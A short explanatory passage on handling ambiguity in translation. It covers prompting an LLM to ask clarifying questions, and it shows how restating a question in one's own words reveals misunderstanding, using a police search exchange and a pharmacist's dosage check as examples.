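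Repeating an ambiguous word such as "bass" doesn't clarify it, so a translation system must ask about the meaning, for example "Is that the fish or the instrument?" A user can tell an LLM to ask such questions before it translates. How well this works is uncertain, because the model must first notice the ambiguity, and models often fail to do so. The instruction is still worth giving when a mistake would have serious consequences, but the text may be ambiguous even if the model asks nothing.

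When the other person is present, the user can also ask them questions. Wolting thought Cruz-Zamora's answers were "appropriate", but "yes" is an appropriate answer to both "Can I search the car?" and "Can I look for the car?". Asking Cruz-Zamora to say in his own words what Wolting wanted to do would have been more likely to reveal which question he had understood. Similarly, a pharmacist can ask customers how many tablets they will take, and if a customer answers "two", the pharmacist can still correct the error.
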